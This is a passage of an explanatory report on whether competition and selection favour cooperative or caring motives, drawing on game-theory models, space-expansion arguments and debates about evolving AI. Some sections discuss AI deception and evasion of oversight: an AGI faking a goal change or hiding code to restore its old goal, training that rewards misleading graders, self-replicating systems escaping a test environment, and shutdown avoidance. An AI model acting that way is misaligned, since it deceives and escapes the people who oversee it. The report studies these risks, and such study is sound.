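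$$(1-\sigma)\,\pi(x,y)+\sigma\,\pi(x,x).$$

This is the utility function of homo moralis with $k=\sigma$. Residents with that value of $k$ choose the action that maximizes the newcomers' average payoff, so newcomers who act differently can only do worse. The proof requires that the residents' best action be unique. If $\sigma$ is above zero and one person's action affects another's payoff, purely selfish types are generally open to invasion, even though nobody can see anyone else's motives.

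The working paper calculates the index $\sigma$ for several ways of meeting. Selection favours the gift when the index is above 1/3. Full siblings who inherit their preferences from their parents have an index of 1/2, which is high enough, but half-siblings have an index of only 1/4. If inheritance is instead cultural, and each child copies a parent with probability $v$ and otherwise copies a random adult, the index for full siblings is $v^2/2$. At $v=0.8$ that is 0.32, just too low. Among business partners who learned their values at school, the index is the share who go into business with a schoolmate, so selection favours the gift only if more than a third of them do.

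In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rises gradually with $k$. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and players who can randomize, homo moralis cooperates with probability $(4k-1)/(1+k)$ when $k$ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and always cooperates from $k=2/3$. Siblings, with $k=1/2$, would cooperate two-thirds of the time.

Homo moralis cares about doing what would work if everyone did it. The other person's welfare doesn't appear in her utility function, so she is not exactly kind. Alger and Weibull discuss an example from the economist Ariel Rubinstein that separates this kind of morality from altruism. Here it is as a story, with one number filled in. Two people reach a narrow door, and each can push ahead or wait. If both push, each gets 0.2. If one pushes and one waits, the one who pushes gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both wait, nobody gets anything. A visitor comes to a country where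 everybody always pushes. A selfish visitor waits, because 1 is better than 0.2, and an altruist also waits, so the local gets 2 with either of them. A visitor with $k=1$ pushes about 54% of the time, because people would do best if everyone pushed that often, and the local averages only 1.04.

Her principle still counts as a cooperative motive if cooperative motives include caring about fairness for its own sake. But its strength depends on assortment, so Alger and Weibull expect the same person to have a different $k$ in her family than in an anonymous market, where it may be close to zero. Their model also needs some symmetry between the parties. It can handle a rich person who could help a poor one if neither knew beforehand which of them would be rich, but it doesn't cover cases where one person was always going to be the weaker party.

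Alger and Weibull show that when preferences are hidden, selection on preferences leads to the same behaviour as selection on strategies alone. A player who gives by reflex earns as much as one who gives on principle, so neither can displace the other. Assortment can therefore explain why selection favours giving, but not why the giver has one motive rather than another.

### Cooperating on condition

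If other players look for a disposition to cooperate, a player might acquire one without caring about anyone. The philosopher David Gauthier defended this possibility in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared a straightforward maximizer, who takes the best action on each occasion, with a constrained maximizer, who cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. Both want only their own points. Gauthier argued that a rational person would choose to be a constrained maximizer if people can recognize each other's dispositions well enough.

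How well is a matter of arithmetic. Let a share $r$ of the population be constrained maximizers. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability $p$. With probability $q$, one of them wrongly trusts a straightforward maximizer who sees through her. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the constrained player averages $1+2rp-(1-r)q$ and the straightforward one $1+4rq$. Constraint pays if

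$$\frac{p}{q}>2+\frac{1-r}{2r}.$$

If constrained agents make up half the population, they must cooperate successfully with each other more than 2.5 times as often as cheats exploit them. That threshold rises to 6.5 times if they make up a tenth of the population.

Peter Danielson, another philosopher, tested the idea in the early 1990s with computer programs that could inspect one another. He objected that Gauthier's player is too generous to be rational. She cooperates even with players who would cooperate with anyone, so she gets 3 points when she could safely get 5 by defecting. Danielson's alternative, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only with players who will cooperate if she does and won't otherwise. She cooperates with other reciprocal cooperators and exploits unconditional cooperators.

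Danielson's criticism is a serious problem for the hope that minds whose motives others can see will be kind. A partner deciding whether to trust you needs to know that you will cooperate with *him*. He has no stake in how you treat people who can't make their cooperation conditional on yours, unless he expects to become one of them. Outsiders are in roughly that position because they have no cooperation to withhold.

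### Rewards that shape learning

Most animals, including people, learn by repeating what felt good, rather than inheriting a finished utility function and calculating with it. Dridi and Akçay modelled selection on these feelings. In their model, each individual's genes fix how rewarding or unpleasant she finds each of the four outcomes of a prisoner's dilemma. She plays the game many times with one partner and gradually does more of what she finds rewarding. The game's actual payoffs, not her feelings about them, determine how many offspring she has.

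A pair can settle permanently into an outcome only if both partners find it rewarding. Two individuals who both enjoy mutual cooperation can therefore learn to cooperate and keep doing so. But if one of them also enjoys giving when she gets nothing back, and her partner enjoys taking, the pair can settle into that outcome too, and she can be exploited for life. If she finds unreturned giving unpleasant, the pair can't settle there.

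In the model, rewards that make mutual cooperation pleasant and being exploited unpleasant tend to be evolutionarily stable. Purely other-regarding rewards evolve only under special combinations of conditions. Selfish rewards, which always lead to defection, also do well, so the model predicts that several kinds of individual may exist. The model supports Millidge's view that competition can make cooperation feel good in itself, but the pleasure that evolves comes from mutual cooperation and rarely from a partner's welfare alone.

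### Players who infer each other's motives

In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues drop the choice between visible and hidden motives. Players in their model can't see each other's utility functions but work them out from behaviour. The main character, the Bayesian Reciprocator, has the utility function

$$U_i=R_i+\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\,B_{ij},$$

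where $R_i$ is her own payoff, $R_j$ is player $j$'s payoff, and $B_{ij}$ is how strongly she believes that $j$ has the same kind of utility function as she does. Someone she is sure about counts as much as she does herself, and someone she is sure is selfish doesn't count at all.

With the gift that costs 1 and gives 3, she gives if $3B>1$, so the threshold is again one-third. She starts with a belief of 1/2 that a stranger is a Reciprocator, so she gives. She splits the other half evenly between a purely selfish type and an altruist who values everyone equally. Suppose that 5% of actions are slips. If Alice fails to give to Bob at their first meeting, Bob's belief that she is a Reciprocator falls from 50% to about 9%, and he stops giving to her. But if Bob had just withheld a gift himself, a Reciprocator in Alice's place might well withhold hers, so her refusal leaves his belief at about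 66% and he keeps giving. Tit-for-tat can't make this distinction because it only copies the other player's last move.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also give a reason selection might favour motives over fixed rules. People rarely face the same game twice, because the number of people, the options and the stakes change, and nobody could have evolved a separate strategy for each combination. A utility function that includes other people's payoffs applies to any of them. In simulations where every interaction was different, Reciprocators sustained cooperation both when players met repeatedly and when strangers could watch each other's behaviour. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they outcompeted the standard fixed strategies and sustained cooperation under a wider range of conditions.

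Of these models, this one comes closest to showing that real concern for others can win a competition. But the selfish rival it beat was short-sighted. That rival maximizes its payoff in the present choice, and never gives a gift now in order to look like a Reciprocator and collect gifts later. The real alternative to a caring player is a far-sighted selfish one, which would give such gifts whenever the future was worth enough.

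Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent, the Reciprocator, a "parochial cooperator" because it values only those it recognises as its own type. Taken literally, their formula gives no weight even to an altruist once the Reciprocator is certain that it is facing an altruist and not another Reciprocator. In practice it has trouble telling the two apart, which gives altruists some protection. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator exploits altruists deliberately.

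### An agent that rewrites its own goals

A paperclip maximizer normally keeps its goal, but *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an exception. Suppose the machine's programmers can still switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise once they could no longer switch it off. So it rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check the change. It does this because it expects to make more paperclips than if they switched it off. When it later becomes powerful enough to do as it likes, it still cares about the programmers because their wishes are part of its goal.

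Miller and colleagues give three conditions for an agent to change its own goal. It must expect the change to serve its *old* goal better, it must care how other agents will treat it, and they must be able to see its goal at least partly. If it is by far the most powerful agent, it does not meet the second condition and keeps its original goal.

Even when all three conditions hold, the agent would do even better by faking the change. It might also really change its goal but hide a program that later restores the old one. Others would look for such tricks, and the changed agent would have to search its own code for them too, since it might not remember planting one. The ability to rewrite goals can also make ordinary reputation less effective. An agent caught breaking a promise can rewrite itself to regain trust, so it has less to lose by breaking promises.

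Kindness is only one of the changes that might benefit an agent. In a negotiation over \$100, a machine that would suffer enormously from getting less than \$80 will probably get \$80, unless it meets another like itself. An agent may also want to keep its ability to lie. Miller and colleagues imagine a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. A defender who can't lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, so an attacker can infer from his silence that it's weak. If nobody believes the defender, the attacker can't tell whether the castle is strong and may settle for raiding the fields.

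A goal that changes by agreement can change again. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each rewrites itself to value both objects equally. A powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks may be worth losing every paperclip, so they agree. The paperclip maximizer has made two reasonable bargains and ended up opposed to the paperclips it originally wanted. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could protect itself by ruling out, at the first change, any later change that would be a loss by its original goal. If a machine had come to care about people through such an agreement, those people would want similar protection.

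### Shortcuts and caring

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the published text of his talk, Millidge argues that human values are shortcuts for agents who don't have the resources to work out every case, rather than an arbitrary set of facts about us.

A commenter on Millidge's talk replied that this confuses two distinctions. One is between valuing friendship for its own sake and valuing it as a means to something else. The other is between working out each time that friendly behaviour is useful and having worked it out years ago and now doing it without reflection. The commenter argued that in both of these last two cases friendship is a means, and the person will drop it when it stops being useful. The commenter had dropped habits in the same way, giving up a childhood rule of asking parents for lifts almost as soon as it stopped being useful, and abandoning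 one kind of appointment calendar after five years when somebody suggested a better one. People who cooperate out of habit might take a little longer to think of betraying an ally than people who calculate each time, but the commenter doesn't regard either as a real friend.

A small calculation supports the commenter's point about shortcuts. Suppose a person has 100 chances to steal, of which two are perfectly safe and worth 5 points each, while getting caught loses her 50. If examining each chance takes 0.2 points of effort, finding the safe ones takes 20 points and gains her 10, so she does better with a flat rule against stealing. If examining each chance takes only 0.05 points, she uses 5 to gain 10 and does better without the rule. Mistakes also favour the rule, since one misjudged theft wipes out the gain from ten safe ones. The rule lasts only as long as thinking takes a lot of effort,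 as Millidge concedes, or is unreliable.

The models of evolved motives don't depend on calculation being difficult. In the example of the shops, the kind owner profits from caring about her rival because her concern changes what he does, however well either of them can calculate. But she profits only if her concern lasts. Once he has raised his price to 6.43, she could earn 38.6 instead of 38.2 by quietly going back to caring only about profit. If he expects her to do that, he won't raise his price. A shortcut she can drop at will therefore can't replace a motive here. She needs something she will keep even when dropping it would earn her more, and caring about him for his own sake would be enough.

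The commenter goes too far in the other direction by treating intrinsic caring as a product of evolution and everything learned in a lifetime as only a means to an end. People come to love particular friends and adopted children, and some take up causes they would die for. No gene specifies any of these, although innate drives surely help. Alger and Weibull's result applies equally whether children get their preferences from genes, parents or school. The models require a preference to persist after it stops being useful to its holder, but they don't require it to be inborn. They leave open whether a learned value in some new kind of mind would persist in this way.

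Millidge's talk also differs from these models on transparency. He suggests that if AIs could read each other's minds, defection would become impossible and many human values would disappear, because nobody would need them. In the models, mind-reading often makes a motive advantageous. Both views can be right, depending on what agents look for in each other. If they can only catch and punish bad acts, a selfish agent behaves well without needing a cooperative motive, but if they choose partners by what those partners would do unwatched, a lasting disposition to cooperate is an advantage. Gauthier's constrained maximizer has such a disposition without caring about anyone, so transparency doesn't guarantee care.

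Another commenter suggested that competition first produced an intrinsic value such as friendship, which then led to cooperation. In Millidge's account, cooperation came first and people then distilled it into values. Dridi and Akçay's model fits the commenter's order, because in it feelings evolve first and cooperative habits grow out of them. Someone who appears to be Millidge replied, conceding that competition doesn't systematically produce goodness but maintaining that it can, and that in humans it did.

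How precisely an agent can target its motives may matter a good deal. Evolution probably had to rely on imprecise motives, such as warmth towards whoever is nearby, which can extend to people who will never repay it. An agent that edits its own goals could be more exact. The machine in Miller and colleagues' story starts by caring only about its programmers, and extends its concern to the rest of humanity when it realises that people it doesn't care about will have reason to fear it. By the same reasoning, it has no reason to care about anyone whose fear makes no difference to it.

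## The case that competition ends in uniform growth maximizers

A motive that benefits its owner among neighbours can still die out over a very long contest, because small differences in growth compound. Suppose one lineage of agents puts everything it has into growth and expands by 5% a period. Another expands by only 4%, because it also spends on music, leisure and care for the weak. If they start out equal, then after $n$ periods the faster lineage is larger by a factor of

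$$\left(\frac{1.05}{1.04}\right)^n,$$

which is 2.6 after 100 periods and about 14,000 after 1,000. Even if the growth maximizers begin as one part in a million of the total, they make up half of it after about 1,440 periods.

Neither lineage in this example attacks the other, and the slower one keeps growing. It suffers only when the two run out of room and have to compete. Most of the debate is about the calculation's other assumptions: that both lineages keep their habits for 1,000 periods, that caring for others never brings enough benefit to make up for the resources it uses, and that nobody intervenes.

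### From the space frontier to rats on an island

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) applies this reasoning to the settlement of space. In Hanson's model, colonists launch probes, or "seeds", towards "oases" such as stars. A seed that lands builds up a colony, which launches more seeds. Colonists differ in what they want, each colony decides for itself, and whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it.

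At the very front there is always another empty oasis ahead. If a colony's usual strategy let two of its seeds survive to found new colonies, some of its descendants could give up the second survivor in exchange for a little more speed. They would pull ahead and become the new front. Let $x$ be the distance from one generation of colonies to the next, $T$ the time between them, and $G$ the number of seeds per colony that survive the trip. The colonists at the front are then the ones whose strategy solves

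$$\max \frac{x}{T}\quad\text{such that}\quad G\ge 1.$$

$G$ is normally exactly 1 at the solution, so on average only one of the seeds a colony launches founds another colony. The losses could be enormous. In one of Hanson's comparisons, a trillion plain seeds are worth as much as a million seeds that can penetrate twice as far, so colonists would spend up to a million times as many resources on each of the tougher seeds. Colonists who would rather keep their resources for something else may well exist, but not at the front. In his model, very few colonists stay behind, and those who do hurry to catch up, so large regions can be left with vast unused resources.

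Hanson was replying to astronomers who had used selection to predict nearly the opposite. Michael Papagiannis expected that only civilizations that gave up material growth would survive the limits of their own star systems, leaving the galaxy to ethical and spiritual ones. Carl Sagan and William Newman expected violent civilizations to destroy themselves with their own weapons. But nearly all violent civilizations would have to destroy themselves for peaceful ones to remain dominant. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 do, and the survivors then grow at 5% per period while the peaceful ones grow at 4%. The survivors make up the thousandfold loss in about 720 periods.

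Bostrom (2004) argued in *The future of human evolution* that evolution among our descendants could keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organization while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. He thought that under certain conditions the only possible remedy was a globally coordinated policy to change which traits lead to success. In the example above, a tax that cut the growth maximizers' rate from 5% to 4% would stop them from gaining ground, as long as no lineage could escape it.

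Settlers who escape an agreed pace are a serious problem at a frontier. In a mailing-list message of March 1998, Hanson explained that the effort needed to catch them rises roughly exponentially with their lead, so the enforcers would need to be at the frontier already. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) said the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. He noted that coordination in biology is only local. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but tribes and species simply compete.

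In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) describes "multipolar traps", in which competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they value, and those who refuse fall behind. In one of his examples, rats on an island have time for art while food is plentiful. Once their numbers reach the limit of the food supply, rats that give up art to gather more food displace the artists, and eventually every rat works all day and is no better fed than before. Alexander argues that spare resources, physical limits and coordination hold such traps back, but he expects technology to weaken all three.

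Millidge disagrees about spare resources. He thinks a population with slack mostly drifts at random, and that cooperative values arose because competition rewarded them. He and Alexander may both be right, about different values. Friendship wins allies, so competition can sustain it, but painting doesn't help a rat get food. *Moloch*, a forum post from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, cautions that an optimization process does not have to destroy everything we value. Whether it does depends on how closely what it rewards is tied to what we want to keep.

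### Races that everyone would like to stop

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, Carlsmith separated two problems that he thinks writers on this subject often confuse. One is a race that leaves all the competitors worse off than some available alternative. Say two rivals have 100 units of resources each, and each spends 40 on weapons because the other does. If both cut their spending to 10, the balance between them stays the same and each has 90 left for its own purposes instead of 60. A paperclip maximizer and a colony of musicians could agree to those cuts despite their different goals, provided each could check on the other, because neither wants to waste resources on weapons.

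The other problem is a rival whose values give it an advantage. Here Carlsmith uses the *strategy-stealing assumption*, a term that the AI researcher Paul Christiano borrowed from the mathematics of games. The assumption is roughly that agents with good values have no built-in handicap, because they can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy lives can build the same rockets, make the same investments and fight the same battles as a paperclip maximizer. The two need to differ only at the end, when they decide how to use the resources.

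A growth maximizer may break this assumption. Suppose burning a galaxy gets you to the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wants to use galaxies, even for paperclips, would hate to do this. The growth maximizer loses nothing it wants, so it burns the galaxy and arrives first. Bargaining doesn't help, because the growth maximizer gains nothing if the burning ends.

That conclusion depends on what the growth maximizer wants. Suppose a race to burn galaxies would leave each side with 10 units, while a treaty would leave each with 50. An agent that wants to end up as large as possible would sign. Only an agent that wants speed or consumption for its own sake would refuse, and Carlsmith admits that picking the one rival that can't be bargained with is a bit of a cheat. Such a rival would also be at a disadvantage, because it has to arm against all the signatories while they save on weapons against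 each other. To come out ahead, it must gain more from burning galaxies than the signatories save, and nobody knows whether the physics of space travel would allow that.

Other handicaps arise even against ordinary opponents. An agent that refuses to lie has fewer options than one that lies when lying helps it. An agent that has to protect fragile human beings gives its enemies something to threaten, and one that stops to consider whether it is doing wrong may lose time. Carlsmith lists all of these as ways the strategy-stealing assumption can fail. They are reasons to doubt that concern for outsiders will survive, because a rival can do without a commitment to protect people who can't help it in return.

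Since a treaty won't stop a rival of this kind, the usual proposal is to prevent such rivals from arising or growing strong, perhaps by banning their creation or by limiting reproduction and expansion into space. Carlsmith finds this frightening too, because anyone able to enforce such rules everywhere could also impose a tyranny or stop the world from changing. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of such control.

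He also doubts that a world of growth maximizers would be as empty as people assume. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would be very intelligent, and if any sophisticated mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. He is less hopeful about love and friendship. The strong might benefit from cooperating with each other, but that gives nobody a reason to be nice to the weak.

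### Why nature is so varied

The diversity of Millidge's plankton is an obvious objection to the prediction of uniformity. He explains it mainly by frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. When one species becomes very common, predators, parasites and competitors gain by specializing against it.

A small change to the opening example shows the effect. Let the fast lineage grow by 5% when it is very rare, but by two percentage points less when it makes up the whole population, so that its rate at a share $s$ is $5-2s$ per cent. The other lineage still grows by 4%. The rates are equal when

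$$5-2s=4,\quad\text{that is,}\quad s=\tfrac12.$$

The fast lineage's share of the total shrinks when it is above one half and grows when it is below, so both lineages survive indefinitely.

This refutes the prediction that everything becomes the same, but it gives much less reason to expect kindness to survive. Suppose a variant of the slower lineage lives in the same way and faces the same enemies, but skips the music and so grows by 4.5%. It would take over the slower lineage's half of the population. Frequency dependence preserves different ways of life, but within each one, the variant with the fewest activities that don't help it grow still outcompetes the others.

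Millidge describes frequency-dependent selection as a smooth version of coalition politics, in which everyone bands together against whoever is taking over. Coalitions could do more to protect values than parasites can, because their members can choose whom to oppose. If members can recognize growth maximizers and object to their goals as well as their size, the coalition can suppress maximizers even when they are rare. That again requires agents who already care about something other than growth.

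Diminishing returns, which Millidge mentions to explain why no single organism takes over, also slightly reduce the growth a lineage loses by pursuing other ends. If growth rises in proportion to investment, a lineage that uses a tenth of its resources for music grows by 4.5% per period instead of 5%, and after 1,000 periods it is behind by a factor of about 118. If growth instead rises with the square root of investment, the lineage loses about a quarter of a percentage point of growth and ends up behind by a factor of about 12. It would keep up only if the last tenth of its resources would have added nothing to growth.

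### Drives, plans and patience

Billions of years of competition have produced animals with drives such as hunger, lust, fear and affection for their young, but no animal known to want as many descendants as possible. These drives led to more descendants in the conditions under which they evolved, and they remain when conditions change. People enjoy sex but use contraception, and hardly any man arranges his life around donating sperm, though doing so could give him many more descendants. This suggests that even fierce selection produces creatures that care about many things other than fitness.

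Animals may have evolved specific drives because wanting fitness directly would have been useless to most of them. A rabbit can't work out which burrow will give it more great-grandchildren, and it won't live long enough to find out. A taste for dry burrows helps it leave descendants with far less thought. But an agent that can plan over centuries could use a single goal, growth, to decide what to do in circumstances that no ancestor ever met, where a collection of old drives might lead it astray.

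Planning doesn't by itself turn drives into the goal of growth, though. Humans are the best planners evolution has produced, and we have used the ability partly to have fewer children. A planner who loves music plans how to get more music. For growth to take over, the members of some lineage have to want growth, and their descendants have to keep wanting it. Selection can then act quickly. If one group raises four children per couple and another raises two, the ratio of the first group's size to the second's doubles every generation and grows about a millionfold in 20 generations. But that only works if the children keep their parents' ways, and in human groups many children leave the group.

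Planning also lets a civilization with other goals postpone them. One that wants to create happy lives can expand as fast as the growth maximizers do, store its purpose as a few extra instructions in each probe, and start on the happy lives once there is nothing left to settle. If the extra instructions slow its probes by one part in a trillion, it falls behind by a hundredth of a light-year over a journey of ten billion light-years. Computers can check copies against one another for errors, so the instructions need not mutate the way genes do. Settlement will eventually end, because the expansion of the universe puts the most distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

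Selection may also have few generations in which to act. *Space races* notes that colonists in Hanson's model make short hops, which leaves time for many generations of selection. Very long hops leave time for only a few, so competition within the species has less influence. In the opening example, the growth maximizers are only 10% ahead after 10 periods.

Waiting takes a lot of self-control, and the patient civilization also has to hold its territory after it stops racing. If attack is easier than defence in space, it may have to spend everything on weapons forever. Some writers are confident that defence is easier, because whoever arrives first can fortify and attackers have to come a long way, but Carlsmith is not confident of this.

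Even if defence is easy, patience protects only values that can be acted on later. An agent that wants paperclips or music can wait a billion years to make them, but one that cares about a sick neighbour, or a species that the expansion would wipe out, has to spend resources on helping them now, while it is still competing. So the argument from drives holds only in part. Planners don't automatically become growth maximizers, and those with distant goals need not lose to them, but competition can still eliminate other values, including care for weak outsiders, the value people would most need future minds to have.

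### Boredom, novelty and the will to think

Even if competition removes kindness, it might keep other things that people value, such as curiosity. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagined a mind with nearly every human value except boredom, and suggested that it might spend the rest of time repeating one ideal experience. Critics replied that boredom is useful to any learner, since an agent that never tries anything new will miss better options.

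A maximizer would explore, but only while it expected to gain more than it used up. Suppose it has material for a billion paperclips, and testing a new design uses up enough for a thousand. If the test has a 1-in-100 chance of finding a method that yields 1% more, the expected gain is 100,000 paperclips, so the maximizer runs the test. After many tests, the chance that another will find such a method may fall to one in ten million. The expected gain is then a single paperclip, so the maximizer stops testing and makes the rest with the same design. People want variety even when they already know the best restaurant in town. Their boredom leads them to explore as a maximizer would while there is a lot to learn, but it keeps them exploring after a maximizer would stop.

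A competitive world may keep learning and inventing for much longer than one run by a lone paperclip maximizer, because when one agent invents a new weapon, the others have new problems to solve. But the inventions would be engines, weapons and defences, and agents would seek novelty only where they expected to gain from it.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the 2026 essay that expects selection to favour the pursuit of intelligence itself, offers a more attractive picture. Intelligence helps with almost everything, so an agent that loves thinking would seem to have an advantage over one that loves paperclips. But thinking uses resources too. Suppose growth requires both thought and material, so that an agent that puts a share $q$ of its resources into thinking grows in proportion to

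$$\sqrt{q}\,(1-q).$$

Growth is largest when the share of resources spent on thinking is $q=1/3$. If that share gives growth of 5%, an agent that loves thinking enough to spend half its resources on it grows by about 4.6%, and after 1,000 periods it is more than 40 times smaller than an agent that spends a third. Selection favours intelligence only as far as it increases growth. Beyond that point, spending on thinking slows growth, as spending on music does. The essay may be right that minds would keep getting smarter for a very long time, but it doesn't follow that they would value knowledge for its own sake or use it to benefit anyone else.

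### Whether AI is bred or wild

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, makes a similar argument about the nearer future of the AI industry. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that natural selection is likely to shape AI systems because they vary, people copy the successful ones, and some do much better than others. In his scenario, companies check what their systems do at first, then remove the checks one at a time to keep up with rivals that have become faster by doing so. Systems that build other systems may eventually produce new generations in minutes, so millions of generations could pass within a human lifetime.

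He expects the winners to be selfish. A company might tell its system never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its own system not to get caught. The rival's system has all the same options and more, so it tends to do better. Selfish machines can spread without anyone designing them to be selfish, and a developer who builds an altruistic one only leaves the market to others.

The value of the extra options depends on the penalties. Suppose a law-abiding system earns its owner 100 a year, while a law-breaking one earns 110 but runs a 5% risk of a fine of 300. The law-breaking system averages 95 after fines, and companies drop it. If the risk of getting caught falls to 2%, it averages 104, and companies copy it. Competition can therefore favour either system, depending on who enforces the rules and how well they can see what the systems do.

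Hendrycks accepts that evolution can produce cooperation, as it did in ants. His argument is about how a species treats what this report calls outsiders. He says a selfish species typically has an advantage over one that is altruistic to *other* species, so AI systems that looked after one another but ignored people would fit his prediction.

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich say they think Hendrycks has the wrong kind of evolution in mind. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in which a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. The more that intelligent agents direct the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. People choose which AI systems to copy, and they can choose docile and obedient ones, as breeders did when they turned wolves into dogs. Boudry and Friederich therefore doubt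 that even intense market competition would favour selfish machines. They agree with Hendrycks, however, that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

Domestication is good evidence that selection doesn't always produce selfishness, but it doesn't ensure kindness, because breeders get the traits they select for. A good guard dog is gentle with the family and bites strangers. A company that wants to beat its competitors may likewise prefer an AI system that treats its owner and customers well and outsiders badly. People who neither own the system nor buy its services have little say in which traits the company selects for.

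*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, revived the evolutionary worry. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. The paper also gives a reason to worry about breeding itself, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, an institute involved in the work, explains in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Farmers selected animals for traits that had no effect on human control, such as milk yield, but people select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may make them harder to control with every generation.

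Boudry argued in a published comment that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close the danger is, and made the same case at greater length in Quillette, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answered that breeders will be able to judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes it hard to rule out rare disasters. Even if testers run a system 10,000 times without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. A system that runs a million times a day could then cause about 300 disasters a day. Müller et al. also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or spread by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that this ability did not come from evolution, but it could let evolution begin.

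Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged by appearances, and that they produced dogs without knowing any genetics. That is true, but dogs were never going to become better planners than their owners, so the analogy is weakest on the point Müller and colleagues criticize. Boudry is more convincing when he argues that a general appeal to precaution ignores the benefits people lose by avoiding a technology, such as nuclear power.

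Boudry's main objection is that a language model in use has no stake in deceiving anyone. A moth deceives predators because mimicry helped its ancestors' genes to spread, but nothing about a model's future copies depends on whether it fools people. He argues that a model only appears to deceive, as a chatbot only appears to love someone when it says so. This argument gives too little weight to training, which keeps whatever internal changes raise a model's score. If misleading the graders raises the score, training will strengthen the habit. Companies also copy the models that customers like. Neither process gives a model a wish to survive, but both can make it better at misleading people.

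Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook's AI research laboratory, has long held a similar view about the drive to dominate. In a 2019 Scientific American essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that this drive comes from our history as social animals, not from intelligence, so a machine that never evolved would lack it unless somebody put it there. Boudry (2025) likewise says in *The Selfish Machine* that the crucial question about a powerful computer is whether natural selection produced it.

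This is a good reason not to expect machines to enjoy power the way an ambitious politician does, but it doesn't show that they won't seek it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, so a machine that plans far enough ahead could avoid shutdown just to fetch the coffee. Boudry thinks this argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related, and he says that today's systems have narrow goals and sit idle until someone gives them a task. One reader answered that agents already pursue goals over short periods, which are quickly getting longer. Another pointed to the AI agents that broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026. That attack is evidence that a system can do harm without evolved drives, but not that selection among wild AI systems has begun.

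Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues but supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Neither side has a way to tell when a process no longer counts as breeding. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) say that regulators can't act on this distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve.

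Boudry takes some comfort from biology about the prospect of AI systems going wild, since parasites almost never kill off their host populations and viruses often become milder. But a parasite that destroyed all its hosts would die with them, while self-replicating AI systems would depend on people in that way only until they could run the power stations and chip factories themselves.

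## Evidence from other animals

Living species are examples of what competition has actually produced, beyond what models show it could produce. Biologists have studied them to find out whether dealing with others made animals intelligent, and whether intelligent social animals become cooperative. If both were true, a capable mind would probably be cooperative, since the same history would have produced both traits.

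### Did social life make primates intelligent?

In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared primate species and found that those in larger groups had a larger neocortex, a brain region involved in learning and memory, relative to the rest of the brain. The amount of fruit in their diet made no difference. He proposed the social brain hypothesis, that primates evolved large brains to manage their relationships. Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, restate it as two linked claims, that animals solve a problem in their environment by living in a close-knit group and that they need big brains to hold the group together.

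Primates need cunning as well as goodwill to hold a group together. The skills that let a monkey keep track of her allies can also help her deceive her rivals, and manipulation is central to some versions of the hypothesis that social life made primates intelligent. Even if the hypothesis is right, it would explain primates' social skill better than it would explain any concern they have for others.

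Alex DeCasien began to doubt the social brain hypothesis as a doctoral student. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, she recalls finding two studies that were both presented as support for it, although one found the largest brains in monogamous species and the other found them in species where both sexes have several mates. She and two colleagues then assembled data on more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) reported that fruit eaters have larger brains than leaf eaters of the same body size, and that group size and mating system did not improve the prediction. Getting fruit may take more intelligence because it is scattered,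 ripens at different times and often has to be extracted from a tough skin. Fruit also supplies more energy to run a brain.

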